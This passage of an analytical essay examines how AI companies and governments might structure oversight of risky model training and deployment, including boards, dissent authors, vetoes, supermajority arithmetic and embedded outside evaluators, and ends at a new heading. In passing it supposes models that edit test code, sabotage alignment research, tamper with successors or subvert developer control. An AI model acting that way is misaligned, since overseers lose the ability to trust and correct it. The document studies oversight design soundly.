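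Suppose the board learns enough to judge for itself in 25% of cases and the managers do in 80%. The board follows the managers when they know enough to judge and it doesn't, which happens in 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%, of cases. The board votes every time, but the managers have real authority more than twice as often. This can happen even when the board's members are diligent and honest.

In the model, closer supervision also discourages the subordinate from investigating, because he gains from doing so only when the superior doesn't decide for herself. He therefore makes less effort as she becomes better informed. A proposer who expects the board to redo everything might likewise investigate his own AI system less thoroughly. The company can limit this by refusing to send the board an incomplete safety case.

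The dissent author helps because he studies the model for the board and has no stake in the launch. He can help much less if the managers control his access to the logs or decide how much of his case the board sees.

OpenAI's committee appears to have struggled with similar constraints. In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members worked part-time. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The restructuring agreements require the company to give the nonprofit reasonable resources, but the company hasn't disclosed what the committee gets.

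Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the committee that month. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and calls these figures subjective. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. He should be harder to reassure with a vague briefing than a director who knows little about training AI. But even he can't read thousands of pages of logs between meetings, so the committee would still need its own staff or a dissent author with good access.

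### Sending every approval up

In 1741, Pope Benedict XIV created the defender of the bond, an official who argues that the marriage is valid in every case where a Catholic court is asked to declare one invalid. For a long time afterwards, if the first court found the marriage invalid, the defender had to appeal, and the couple couldn't remarry in church until a second court agreed. Because the appeal was mandatory, it didn't depend on the defender's courage, and nobody could bargain with him to drop it.

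Later rules made the second review quicker, and in 2015 Pope Francis abolished it as a general requirement. Many bishops had asked for a faster and more accessible process. Francis kept the defender as official critic, and the defender can still appeal. The first decision now takes effect unless someone appeals in time, and the appeal court can quickly confirm it if the appeal is plainly a delaying tactic.

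The table helps explain the appeal of that change. Sending every approval to the board would reduce the loss from 348d to 201d, but the board would vote 923 times instead of 197. Each extra vote would save only about 0.2d. The votes that follow "do not proceed" save about 3.5d each, because the dissent author has already picked out the models most likely to be unsafe. Automatic review is worthwhile only if the burden of holding a vote is less than 0.2d and the members stay alert through hundreds of routine cases.

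This argument fails if the dissent author is no better than chance at identifying unsafe models, which may happen when a model is good at manipulating evidence. The company could therefore require board approval, whatever the dissent author's verdict, for the few decisions where hidden manipulation would do the most damage, including letting a model train its successor. The verdict would still determine whether other decisions go to the board.

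### Keeping a dispute away from the board

The easiest way to avoid the board is to soften the verdict. If "do not proceed" sends the decision to the board and "serious reservations" doesn't, the dissent author will come under pressure to choose the weaker wording. He may agree readily, since he has to work with these colleagues next month and the stronger verdict would delay them by weeks. At Anthropic, executives who wanted to avoid a vote could describe marginal risk as one consideration among several, because it would then count as having played less than a major role.

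Defining each verdict in advance helps. "Do not proceed" could mean that the dissent author thinks the model has more than a 10% chance of being unsafe, and he could record his estimate too. Under pressure, he might still write 9% to keep the case from the board. The secretary could send the board a random tenth of the cases with milder verdicts, so that nobody could be sure a milder verdict would avoid review. If half the triggers for unsafe models were still suppressed, this sampling would cut wrongful approvals only from 26.0% to 23.9%, so most of its benefit would have to come from discouraging pressure on the author.

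Private settlements are harder to judge, because some of them improve the project. The proposer might agree to bar the model from editing test code in exchange for a lower verdict from the dissent author, and the board could well have ordered the same restriction. But the board never learns of the dispute, and the proposer can quietly restore the model's permissions later. The dissent author may also have had no right to settle the objection on everyone else's behalf.

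The company should allow these conversations but make the dissent author register his first verdict before they begin. If he lowers it later, the secretary can send the board both verdicts with the terms of the agreement, and any two members can still call for a vote. The terms should become conditions of the approval, so that the proposer can't drop them without seeking approval again. Thiokol's managers could not have withdrawn their engineers' recommendation so quietly if a rule like this had sent both versions to senior NASA officials.

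The last way to get around the board is to tire out its members. Under the rule in the example, a company that makes 20 decisions a year would expect about four board votes, and more than nine in ten would concern safe models. Members could easily start to treat objections as a formality. An executive can speed this up by sending them minor questions in the name of caution, as can a dissent author who objects to everything. If fatigue made each member as likely to support an unsafe model as to oppose it, the board would approve half the unsafe models it reviewed, and wrongful approvals would double from 12.0% to 24%.

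The board should have a few staff who answer to it and can check the disputed evidence before the meeting. It should also record how many hours members spend on each case. If members have time to study only four cases properly and ten arrive, the company should openly narrow the trigger for board review or find members more time. Otherwise, members will choose six cases to skim without anyone else knowing which.

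## When only a supermajority can override the case against

Under an escalation rule, a board that splits four to three can approve a model the dissent author wanted to stop. Under a veto rule, his verdict of "do not proceed" blocks the project unless a supermajority of the board, here five of the seven members, votes to override it.

### The procedure

The dissent author files his verdict with the board's secretary, and work on the project stops that day. The executive still answers his objections in writing, and the project ends if they persuade her. Otherwise, the proposer can ask the board for an override, and the members hear both sides and vote in person. The veto stands if the proposer never asks, if too few members attend, or if the vote falls short of a supermajority.

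The proposer has the burden of persuasion, as he does under escalation, but here it is heavier because he has to convince five members, while the dissent author only has to leave three unconvinced. An undecided member therefore counts on the dissent author's side. The company should word the question accordingly, for example by asking members whether they are satisfied that the risk is below the limit it set in advance. If the chair instead asks whether the dissent author has proved his case, some members will vote as though he had to show that the model is unsafe. That would shift the burden back to him, as happened to Thiokol's engineers.

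An override should apply to one version of the model and one list of tasks. The proposer shouldn't get another vote on the same plan without new evidence, since three independent votes would nearly triple an unsafe model's chance of passing.

### What one more vote changes

Suppose, as before, that each member independently votes to go ahead with 30% of unsafe models and 80% of safe ones. If p is the chance that one member votes to go ahead, the chance that exactly k of the seven do so is C(7,k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, where C(7,k) is the number of ways to choose k members from seven. For an unsafe model, the chance of exactly five votes is 21 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7², or 2.5%. Adding the chances of six and seven votes gives 2.9%. Requiring at least five votes therefore lets through 2.9% of unsafe models and 85.2% of safe ones, compared with 12.6% and 96.7% under a bare majority.

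Only projects that the dissent author objects to and the executive approves reach the board. He still objects to 80% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones, and she approves 40% and 95%. The overall approval rates under the veto are

unsafe models: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 40% × 2.9% = 8.9%

safe models: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 95% × 85.2% = 92.2%.

The table compares these voting requirements with others for the same 1,000 models. A wrongful approval is again 49 times as bad as a wrongful block.

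| Votes needed after "do not proceed" | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four (escalation) | 12.0% | 94.4% | 348d |
| Five (veto) | 8.9% | 92.2% | 293d |
| Six | 8.1% | 87.0% | 323d |
| Seven | 8.0% | 80.0% | 386d |

Escalation and the five-vote veto give different results only when the board splits four to three in favour. In the example, that happens for about 1.6 unsafe models and 20.7 safe ones, so 7.0% of the models in this group are unsafe, well above the executive's 2% limit. After a five-to-two vote, 0.8% are unsafe. The veto blocks the whole four-to-three group, making about 13 wrongful blocks for each wrongful approval it prevents. It is therefore the better rule if a wrongful approval is more than about 13 times as bad as a wrongful block. Requiring six votes would be worthwhile only if a wrongful approval were more than about 124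 times as bad.

The veto can't stop a model that the dissent author never flags. Some 8.9% of unsafe models still get through, and 8.0 percentage points of that are models that drew a milder verdict and so never reached the board. Even a unanimous board couldn't bring the figure below 8.0%. The fifth vote therefore saves only about 55d. Sending every approval to the board would save the company 147d, but it would require hundreds more votes.

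Requiring a fifth vote also helps less if members copy each other. If all seven always voted the same way, a four-vote rule and a five-vote rule would produce the same decisions.

### Absent members and recusals

A two-thirds rule has to specify whether the fraction applies to all members or only to those who attend. On a board of seven, two-thirds of all members, rounded up, is five. But if the rule counts only those who attend and four are enough for a valid meeting, three people can override the veto. The board would then pass 8.4% of the unsafe models that reach it instead of 2.9%. A proposer could get this result by scheduling the meeting when members are likely to be away, such as in August.

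Counting all seven members prevents that, but an absence then has the same effect as a vote for the veto. With one member away, the proposer needs five of the other six, and the share of safe models that pass falls from 85.2% to 65.5%. With two away, he needs all five who are left, and the share falls to 32.8%. The dissent author would then have a reason to prefer a vote when members are away.

Recusals for conflicts of interest create the same difficulty. If recused members stay in the count, an opponent of the project can block it by finding conflicts among its supporters. If they drop out of the count, a single recusal reduces the requirement from five votes to four. A better solution is to name substitutes in advance, in a fixed order, and have the secretary apply a written test for conflicts, so that neither side can choose who sits.

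American law sets some supermajorities as a share of the members voting and others as a fixed number of votes. Congress can override a presidential veto if two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber agree and a quorum is present, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate*. The Endangered Species Committee needs at least five votes to exempt a project from wildlife protections, however many members attend. Members must vote in person, not through representatives, according to the text of the law in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation*.

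Requiring a fixed number of votes sets a lower bar as the committee grows. The committee consists of six federal officials and one person from each affected state. Five votes are a supermajority when one state is affected and the committee has seven members, but only a bare majority when three states are affected and it has nine. A company whose rule requires five votes should also specify the size of the board.

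### Members who vote strategically

So far each member has voted according to her own view of the model. A more calculating member might notice that her vote matters only when it changes the result, and ask what she should believe in that case. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied jurors who reason this way in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). According to Coughlan's summary in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000), they concluded that when a conviction must be unanimous, such jurors don't simply vote on their own impression of the evidence, and the jury convicts more innocent people and acquits more guilty ones. In the company, overriding the veto corresponds to convicting, and a wrongful approval to convicting an innocent person.

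Suppose an override required all seven votes. By the time a project reaches the board, the dissent author has objected, the executive has approved it, and the risk is 8.1%. A member who dislikes what she reads might put it at 23.7%. If the decision were hers alone, she would stop the project. But her vote can change the result only if the other six have all voted to go ahead. If they voted honestly, their agreement would lower her estimate of the risk to below 0.1%, so she should join them despite her doubts.

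But the others can reason the same way, and their agreement then means much less. Their voting is stable when members with doubts vote to go ahead about 36% of the time, because at that rate a doubtful member has no reason to prefer either vote. The board then passes 1.6% of the unsafe models that reach it, compared with 0.02% if everyone voted honestly. It also passes 38.6% of the safe ones, compared with 21.0%. With seven members, unanimity still lets through fewer unsafe models than the five-vote rule does, but it blocks most of the safe ones. The case against unanimity is stronger in larger groups.

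The five-vote rule avoids the problem in this example. Under it, a doubtful member's vote decides the matter only if the others are split four to two in favour. Given that split and her own doubts, she should put the risk at 7.0% and vote against the project, as she would have done anyway. A member who likes the project should put the risk at 0.8% and vote for it, so nobody gains by hiding her opinion. This result depends on the figures and on the members agreeing about how bad each mistake would be, but it is a reason to be wary of demanding unanimity just because it sounds safest.

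*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory in a laboratory. Groups of three or six subjects made jury-like decisions under majority or unanimity rule, with or without a discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information suggested innocence, as the theory predicted. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicted.

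Coughlan's defence of unanimity takes account of mistrials and communication between jurors, both of which matter for a board. Members who want the same thing can tell each other their doubts before they vote, so nobody has to guess what the others know. Feddersen was less hopeful, and told Chen that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought" (Chen 2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*). A simple precaution is to have each member write down her estimate of the risk before the discussion starts, so that a doubt is on record even if she later votes with the majority.

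### The Endangered Species Committee

The Endangered Species Committee shows how such a rule works when powerful people want a project to go ahead. American federal agencies may not carry out, fund or authorise anything likely to threaten the survival of an endangered species. If government wildlife experts find that a project would do so and see no workable alternative, the project must stop unless the committee exempts it. Congress set up the committee in 1978, after protection of a small fish, the snail darter, halted a dam in Tennessee.

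The ordinary procedure puts a heavy burden on the applicant for an exemption. The committee must find that there is no reasonable alternative, that the project's benefits "clearly outweigh" those of other courses, and that it has regional or national significance. The applicant must also have made no irreversible commitment of resources that would rule out the alternatives. A company could benefit from copying this last condition, because a board will find it harder to uphold a veto if the proposer has already promised the model to customers. Officials have up to 20 days to check the application and 140 days to report on it, and the committee then has 30 days to decide.

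Few projects have reached the committee. It refused to exempt a Tennessee dam but exempted one in Wyoming, according to The Lens' *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico*. Brown (2026) recalls in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* that in 1992 it exempted logging in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lives. Agencies seldom have a reason to apply for an exemption, because the experts usually find that a project isn't a serious threat or suggest a change that would make it acceptable. There are too few cases to judge whether five votes is the right number, but they do suggest that a strong veto can have most of its effect by getting people to change their plans.

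On 31 March 2026, the committee exempted all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. This was only the third exemption ever, according to Time (2026), and *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* (Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026) calls it the broadest in the law's history. JPT's *Trump Administration Exempts Gulf of Mexico Drilling From Endangered Species Protections* reports that all six officials who voted were in favour. The meeting lasted 15 minutes, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (2026).

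The five-vote requirement had no real effect, because under the same law the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains that the law doesn't define national security or specify what the finding must contain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent his finding on 13 March. He was concerned that lawsuits could disrupt oil production while the United States was at war with Iran. Most committee members said they had no discretion to refuse him. The process took 18 days and skipped the usual application, hearing and report.

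Government experts had concluded in 2025 that ships serving the industry were likely to put the survival of the Rice's whale at risk, but they had also proposed a way to reduce collisions. The ordinary route might well have failed, because an applicant would have had to show that no such alternative existed. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposed the exemption, argues in *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* that there was no emergency, since the government had not denied any permits under the Act. That doesn't strictly contradict Hegseth, whose stated worry was about what courts might do next.

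The exemption also ended some of the scrutiny that had prompted it. In June 2026, a federal court in Maryland dismissed a challenge to the experts' 2025 opinion because the exemption had made the challenge moot, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision* (2026). Another court dismissed three challenges to the exemption itself because only appeals courts may hear them, as Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) explains. Environmental groups had withdrawn their petitions from the appeals court. The oil and gas industry brought the remaining case there, over whether the committee can attach conditions, and the court was due to hear it on 6 January 2027. None of these rulings settled whether the Defense Secretary's reasons were good enough.

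An AI company will also want an emergency exemption. If attackers are exploiting a flaw that only the new model can repair quickly, waiting three weeks for a board vote might be more dangerous than deploying the model. But if the chief executive can decide what counts as an emergency, he can call a rival's launch date one and bypass the veto whenever it gets in his way.

The rule should therefore list the emergencies that count and require two people who don't report to the proposer to confirm that one is happening. The exemption should permit only the work needed to deal with the emergency and lapse after a week unless five board members vote to extend it. It should never cover an irreversible step, such as publishing the model's weights.

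### Presidential vetoes and bargaining

Since 1789, American presidents have had a veto that a supermajority of Congress can override. The Congressional Research Service (2015) counted 1,500 regular vetoes, of which Congress overrode 110, or 7.3%. The rate has been higher since 1961, at 38 of 245 vetoes, or 15.5% (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Presidents had also made 1,066 pocket vetoes, which kill a bill while Congress is adjourned and which Congress can't override. A dissent author could similarly avoid an override by filing just before the board's summer break, so the secretary needs the power to call a special meeting.

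These rates don't show how often an override attempt succeeds, because Congress doesn't try to override every veto. In 1975 and 1976, the president issued 32 regular vetoes, the House attempted 17 overrides and Congress overrode eight, according to Brookings (2024). That is a quarter of the vetoes but nearly half of the House's attempts. A company should therefore record how many vetoes the proposer accepted without asking for a vote.

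A bill can lose much of its support once it is vetoed. In January 2026, the House failed to override President Trump's vetoes of two infrastructure bills that Congress had passed unanimously, according to KSL's *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes*. On one of the bills, a water project in Colorado, 35 Republicans joined all 213 Democrats in voting to override, as The Conclave's *Dozens of House Republicans defy Trump* reports. Those 248 votes would be 57% of a full House, well short of two-thirds, because many members who had let the bill through weren't willing to defy the president over it.

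A dissent author has no such hold over the board. If anyone can pressure its members, it is the chief executive, who may want the override. The low rate at which Congress overrides presidents is therefore a poor guide to how often a company's board would override an employee.

Presidents also gain a great deal of influence from vetoes they never issue. The Congressional Research Service notes that because overrides are rare, Congress usually has to accommodate the president's position before a veto. *Presidential Vetoes*, an official account of the power, adds that a threat can change a bill long before it reaches the president. Similarly, a dissent author could tell the proposer in March that he will object in June unless people check every code change the model makes. If the proposer agrees, the project becomes safer and the board doesn't have to meet.

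The dissent author could use the same threat to get more staff for his own team or to settle a quarrel. Colorado Democrats accused Trump of vetoing the water project to punish their state for imprisoning Tina Peters, a former election official. Whether or not that was true, anyone with a veto can be suspected of using it for an unrelated purpose. The dissent author should put each demand in writing and tie it to a specific danger, and the secretary should keep a copy. The negotiations should exclude demands about budgets or appointments.

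### Who would get the job

Some people who want more vetoes within AI companies argue that decisions to proceed and to stop should be treated differently. A company can usually reverse a decision to stop, but it may be unable to reverse a release. They would require every group that reviews a risky deployment to sign off, but would expect each group to defer to leadership in ordinary disagreements. If four groups each independently approved 40% of unsafe models and 95% of safe ones, all four would approve only 2.6% of the unsafe models and about 81% of the safe ones.

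Supporters of a veto cite Challenger as a launch that a veto would have prevented. It would have helped only if it had belonged to Thiokol's engineers, because the company already had something close to a veto and its managers gave it up.

Critics point out that the power attached to a job affects who gets it. An executive might appoint her sharpest critic as an adviser because she can ignore him, but choose somebody easier to work with if the job came with the power to stop her projects. The company may be better off with a perceptive adviser who has to argue for his objections than with a less perceptive person who has a veto but finds nothing wrong.

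Suppose the company in the running example responds to the veto by appointing someone who objects to fewer unsafe models but to just as many safe ones. If he catches 74% of the unsafe models instead of 80%, the five-vote veto does no better than escalation with the original dissent author. It does no better than the advisory rule only if his rate falls to 22%, which would make him hardly more likely to object to an unsafe model than to a safe one. The argument about appointments is therefore a serious reason to choose escalation over a veto, but a much weaker reason to make the case against merely advisory.

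The same figures apply if the company keeps its dissent author but he becomes reluctant to object. He may be less willing to veto a model than to send a case to the board, which can feel like asking for a second opinion, because by vetoing he stops his colleagues' work and shows that he thinks they are badly wrong. He may then veto only when he is sure of a disaster. The veto's advantage over escalation disappears if he withholds about one in fourteen of the objections he would otherwise make to unsafe models.

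A temporary veto would make it easier for the dissent author to act. He could stop the project for ten working days with a verdict of "not yet" while someone runs a test he names. He would then have to choose between a full veto and letting the project go on. To keep the executive from picking a timid dissent author, the board could appoint him itself for a fixed term and require its own approval to dismiss him.

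### Compliant board members

The people who vote on overrides may also owe their jobs to someone who wants the project. A chief executive who can influence appointments to the board needs five loyal members to override every veto. Under escalation he would need only four, so the veto makes the board harder to control, but it also gives him more reason to try.

When an override requires a supermajority, unanimous support for it can be a bad sign. *When Consensus Acquits*, a study of courts that may have been captured, points out that an honest court and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when all the judges agree. It connects this with the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under whose rules a defendant was acquitted if every judge voted to convict.

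Suppose there is a 10% chance that the chief executive controls all seven board members, who then vote to go ahead whatever the evidence. A seven-to-nothing vote leaves a 3.0% risk that the model is unsafe, which is above the 2% limit. A five-to-two vote leaves a 0.8% risk, because the two dissents show that he doesn't control all seven. An honest board will also approve safe models unanimously, so a company shouldn't treat unanimous approval as a refusal. If it did, a chief executive with seven loyal members would ask one to vote against him. But when all seven override a serious objection after a short meeting, an outside reviewer should ask to see the estimates they wrote down beforehand.

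### Vetoes held by governments and outside evaluators

Placing the veto outside the company keeps the company's own leaders from appointing compliant people to hold it. Proposals published in 2026 differ on whether anyone outside should have a veto.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June, would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models, to evaluate them before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a model, and that the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. This is close to an advisory rule that favours the developer by default. If CAISI had too few staff, models would reach the public before it had finished testing them. On 10 June, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block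 or reverse deployments that failed its tests.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) also proposes keeping a model off the market if it fails a mandatory review. Either CAISI or private auditors licensed by the government could review models. Sexton warns that auditors paid by developers could approve models without proper scrutiny, and that a government agency could take years to reach a decision when new models appear every few months. He would raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million.

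The FRONTIER Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced in July, takes a middle course. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. But Sexton notes that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. Without an emergency order, the release would proceed.

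A government veto brings a danger that a company board's veto doesn't. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. By Sexton's account, this followed another company's report that it had found a way around the model's safeguards, rather than a systematic finding that Fable 5 was more dangerous than similar models. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton therefore argues that the government already has a veto in practice, and that the choice is whether to set rules for it. He wants decisions to block a model to be temporary and reversible where possible, with as much of the reasoning made public as security allows.

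None of these proposals lets a board or committee override the outside veto by a supermajority vote. A legislature could provide some of the same protection by making a block expire after, say, 60 days unless the agency published its evidence and a panel from outside the administration agreed to renew it. That would limit the damage from a political veto without letting a developer get past the veto by waiting for an overworked agency to miss a deadline.

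These proposals also mainly cover public releases, and a veto over releases wouldn't stop the internal use planned in the running example. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could stop it, because the Secretary may restrict a model during development. But an auditor would first have to report an imminent catastrophe, and slightly biased safety research may not look like one until several models later.

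## Ways round the rule before anyone votes

All four rules assume that a competent dissent author has seen the evidence and written the case against the project in time. A proposer who expects a damaging objection can undermine any of these conditions weeks before the executive or the board looks at the project. The verdict is then too weak to matter, or the company never asks for one.

### Choosing the dissent author

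Suppose five employees could write the case against. They would object to 90%, 80%, 80%, 60% and 40% of unsafe models, and each would also object to 20% of safe ones. Someone who wants the project to go ahead will try to get the employee with the 40% rate appointed. Under the escalation rule, with the same 1,000 models and the same board as before, the company's expected loss with that employee is 691d. Choosing the writer by lot gives an average detection rate of 70% and reduces the expected loss to 434d.

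If the proposer could reject one candidate, he would reject the best one, and the expected loss would rise to 477d. If the board could then reject one too, and removed the weakest, the expected loss would fall to 405d.

The proposer can influence the people who write the case without having a formal say in their appointment. If people who write "do not proceed" never get the job again, the others will notice. The company can look for this by comparing how often authors write another case after objecting and after not objecting. With only a few objections a year, the comparison will take a long time to show a pattern, so the company should also record who suggested each candidate.

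Money can influence outside critics in the same way. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two firms already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do the job honestly, but a harsh report could put much more of its business with Anthropic at risk than the evaluation fee.

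Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that will assess OpenAI's tests, accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, sells tools for studying the inner workings of AI models. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but OpenAI may try again, which gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with it. A company should publish all its dealings with an assessor and sign no other contracts with the assessor for some years afterwards.

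### Deciding what counts as a covered decision

A proposer can avoid the mandated case against his plan by describing the plan as something other than training or deployment. In the running example, he might let a few researchers "try out" the new model on alignment work. If they find it useful and give it more to do, it could be doing most of the research six months later without anyone having made a decision called deployment.

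A rule that covers only public releases would miss even more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems covertly work against their developers, argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. A model in internal use might also tamper with its successor long before either is released.

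The board's secretary can find unrecorded decisions by comparing the company's approved uses with its access logs. If a model can edit training code and no case against mentions that permission, somebody has made a covered decision without recording it. The rule should define covered decisions by what the model will be able to do. It might require a case against before any model can change training code, work unattended for more than a day or reach the open internet. Doubtful decisions should count as covered unless someone outside the proposer's team exempts them in writing.

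A developer can also weaken an outside assessment by narrowing its scope, which limits what the assessors can find. METR's first embedded assessment at OpenAI will look for misbehaviour in one training run, the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR will choose its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The public would learn little about OpenAI's other training runs from a good result on this one. thezvi objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

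### Splitting one large step into small ones

Suppose the company requires a case against only for steps that add at least 2% to the risk of serious harm. The proposer could split the plan into ten steps that each add 1.5%. None would need a case against, but if the risks were independent, the chance that at least one step caused serious harm would be 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%.

Other regulators have also had to deal with people splitting things up to avoid a rule. In 2008, the European Court of Justice ruled in a dispute over Madrid's M-30 ring road that authorities can't escape environmental review by splitting up a project and ignoring the combined effect. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, adding together those they know one person has made in a day. Because people could still spread the money over a week, Congress also made it a crime to break up transactions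 to avoid the report. If a company adds up only one month's changes, it can expect proposers to hold some back until the next month.

A run of small approvals for one model, none with a case against, is a sign that a larger decision has been split into smaller ones. A good defence is to compare each request with the permissions the model had at its last full review. If the model could only read code when the board last examined it, but can now also write code, test it and start training runs, the next small request should trigger a review of all those changes.

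A cautious rollout is still possible. A proposer who plans to expand the model's work in four stages can submit the whole plan at the start, so the dissent author can argue against the final stage before the first one begins.

A company can also split up the people who look for danger. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work among existing teams by subject. OpenAI replied that the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain. On either account, different people are responsible for different dangers. A cybersecurity specialist might pass a model because it can't reach the internet, while a research specialist passes it on the assumption that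 it can. The dissent author should cover the whole plan, even if specialists supply the parts.

### Withholding evidence from the critic

Even a good dissent author with a properly defined case can criticise only what he sees. OpenAI's terms for admitting outside assessors in November 2026 show how many separate controls a company can keep.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot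 with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access, according to UA.News, citing TechCrunch (*Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). The table compares this arrangement with two of OpenAI's.

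| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Conversations with staff | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI approves beforehand | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
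| Redaction | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture |
| Publication | Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain what limited them | Transluce has editorial control, but can publish nothing about internal-only models | Anthropic has given up the right to block publication |

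OpenAI's terms improve on some earlier ones. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Transluce will now report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and Apollo can say when redactions weaken its evidence, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

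Outside assessors may be unable to publish what a company's employees tell them. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that monitors were off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. Employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved can also approach the assessors, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company must be told before a substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a manager will probably keep quiet.

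The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for the running example, in which the company never plans to release the model. If Transluce found that such a model was sabotaging alignment research, the public wouldn't hear about it from Transluce. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would, because it receives the complete report, so a board committee gets evidence that the company's executives haven't filtered. Transluce can also take disputes about access and redaction to the committee. But Transluce's published terms don't require any decision to wait while the committee reads the report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions.

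### Employee-like access and what OpenAI delivered

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Several safety researchers said the November terms fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an assessor has overlooked. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves members of some of the research teams and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

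OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The company linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in its announcement, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes. OpenAI had promised independent assessments of its safety controls under that voluntary agreement.

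The critics are right about the wording of the pledge, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It's less clear whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or is working towards it. The company and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027, with deeper access and information on how test results affect release decisions. If the terms of that assessment are no better than these, it will be much harder to believe that OpenAI is working towards the pledge.

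Inside a company, the dissent author should keep a similar log of every request, with the answer and its date. The executive can then treat an unexplained refusal as evidence about the model. As an invented example, suppose that even among models the dissent author doesn't object to, proposers refuse a request for 30% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A refusal would then triple the odds that the model is unsafe, raising the risk after a milder verdict from 1.3% to 3.8%, above the executive's 2% limit. She should therefore hold the project until the dissent author gets the material or someone independent confirms that there is a good reason to withhold it.

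### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

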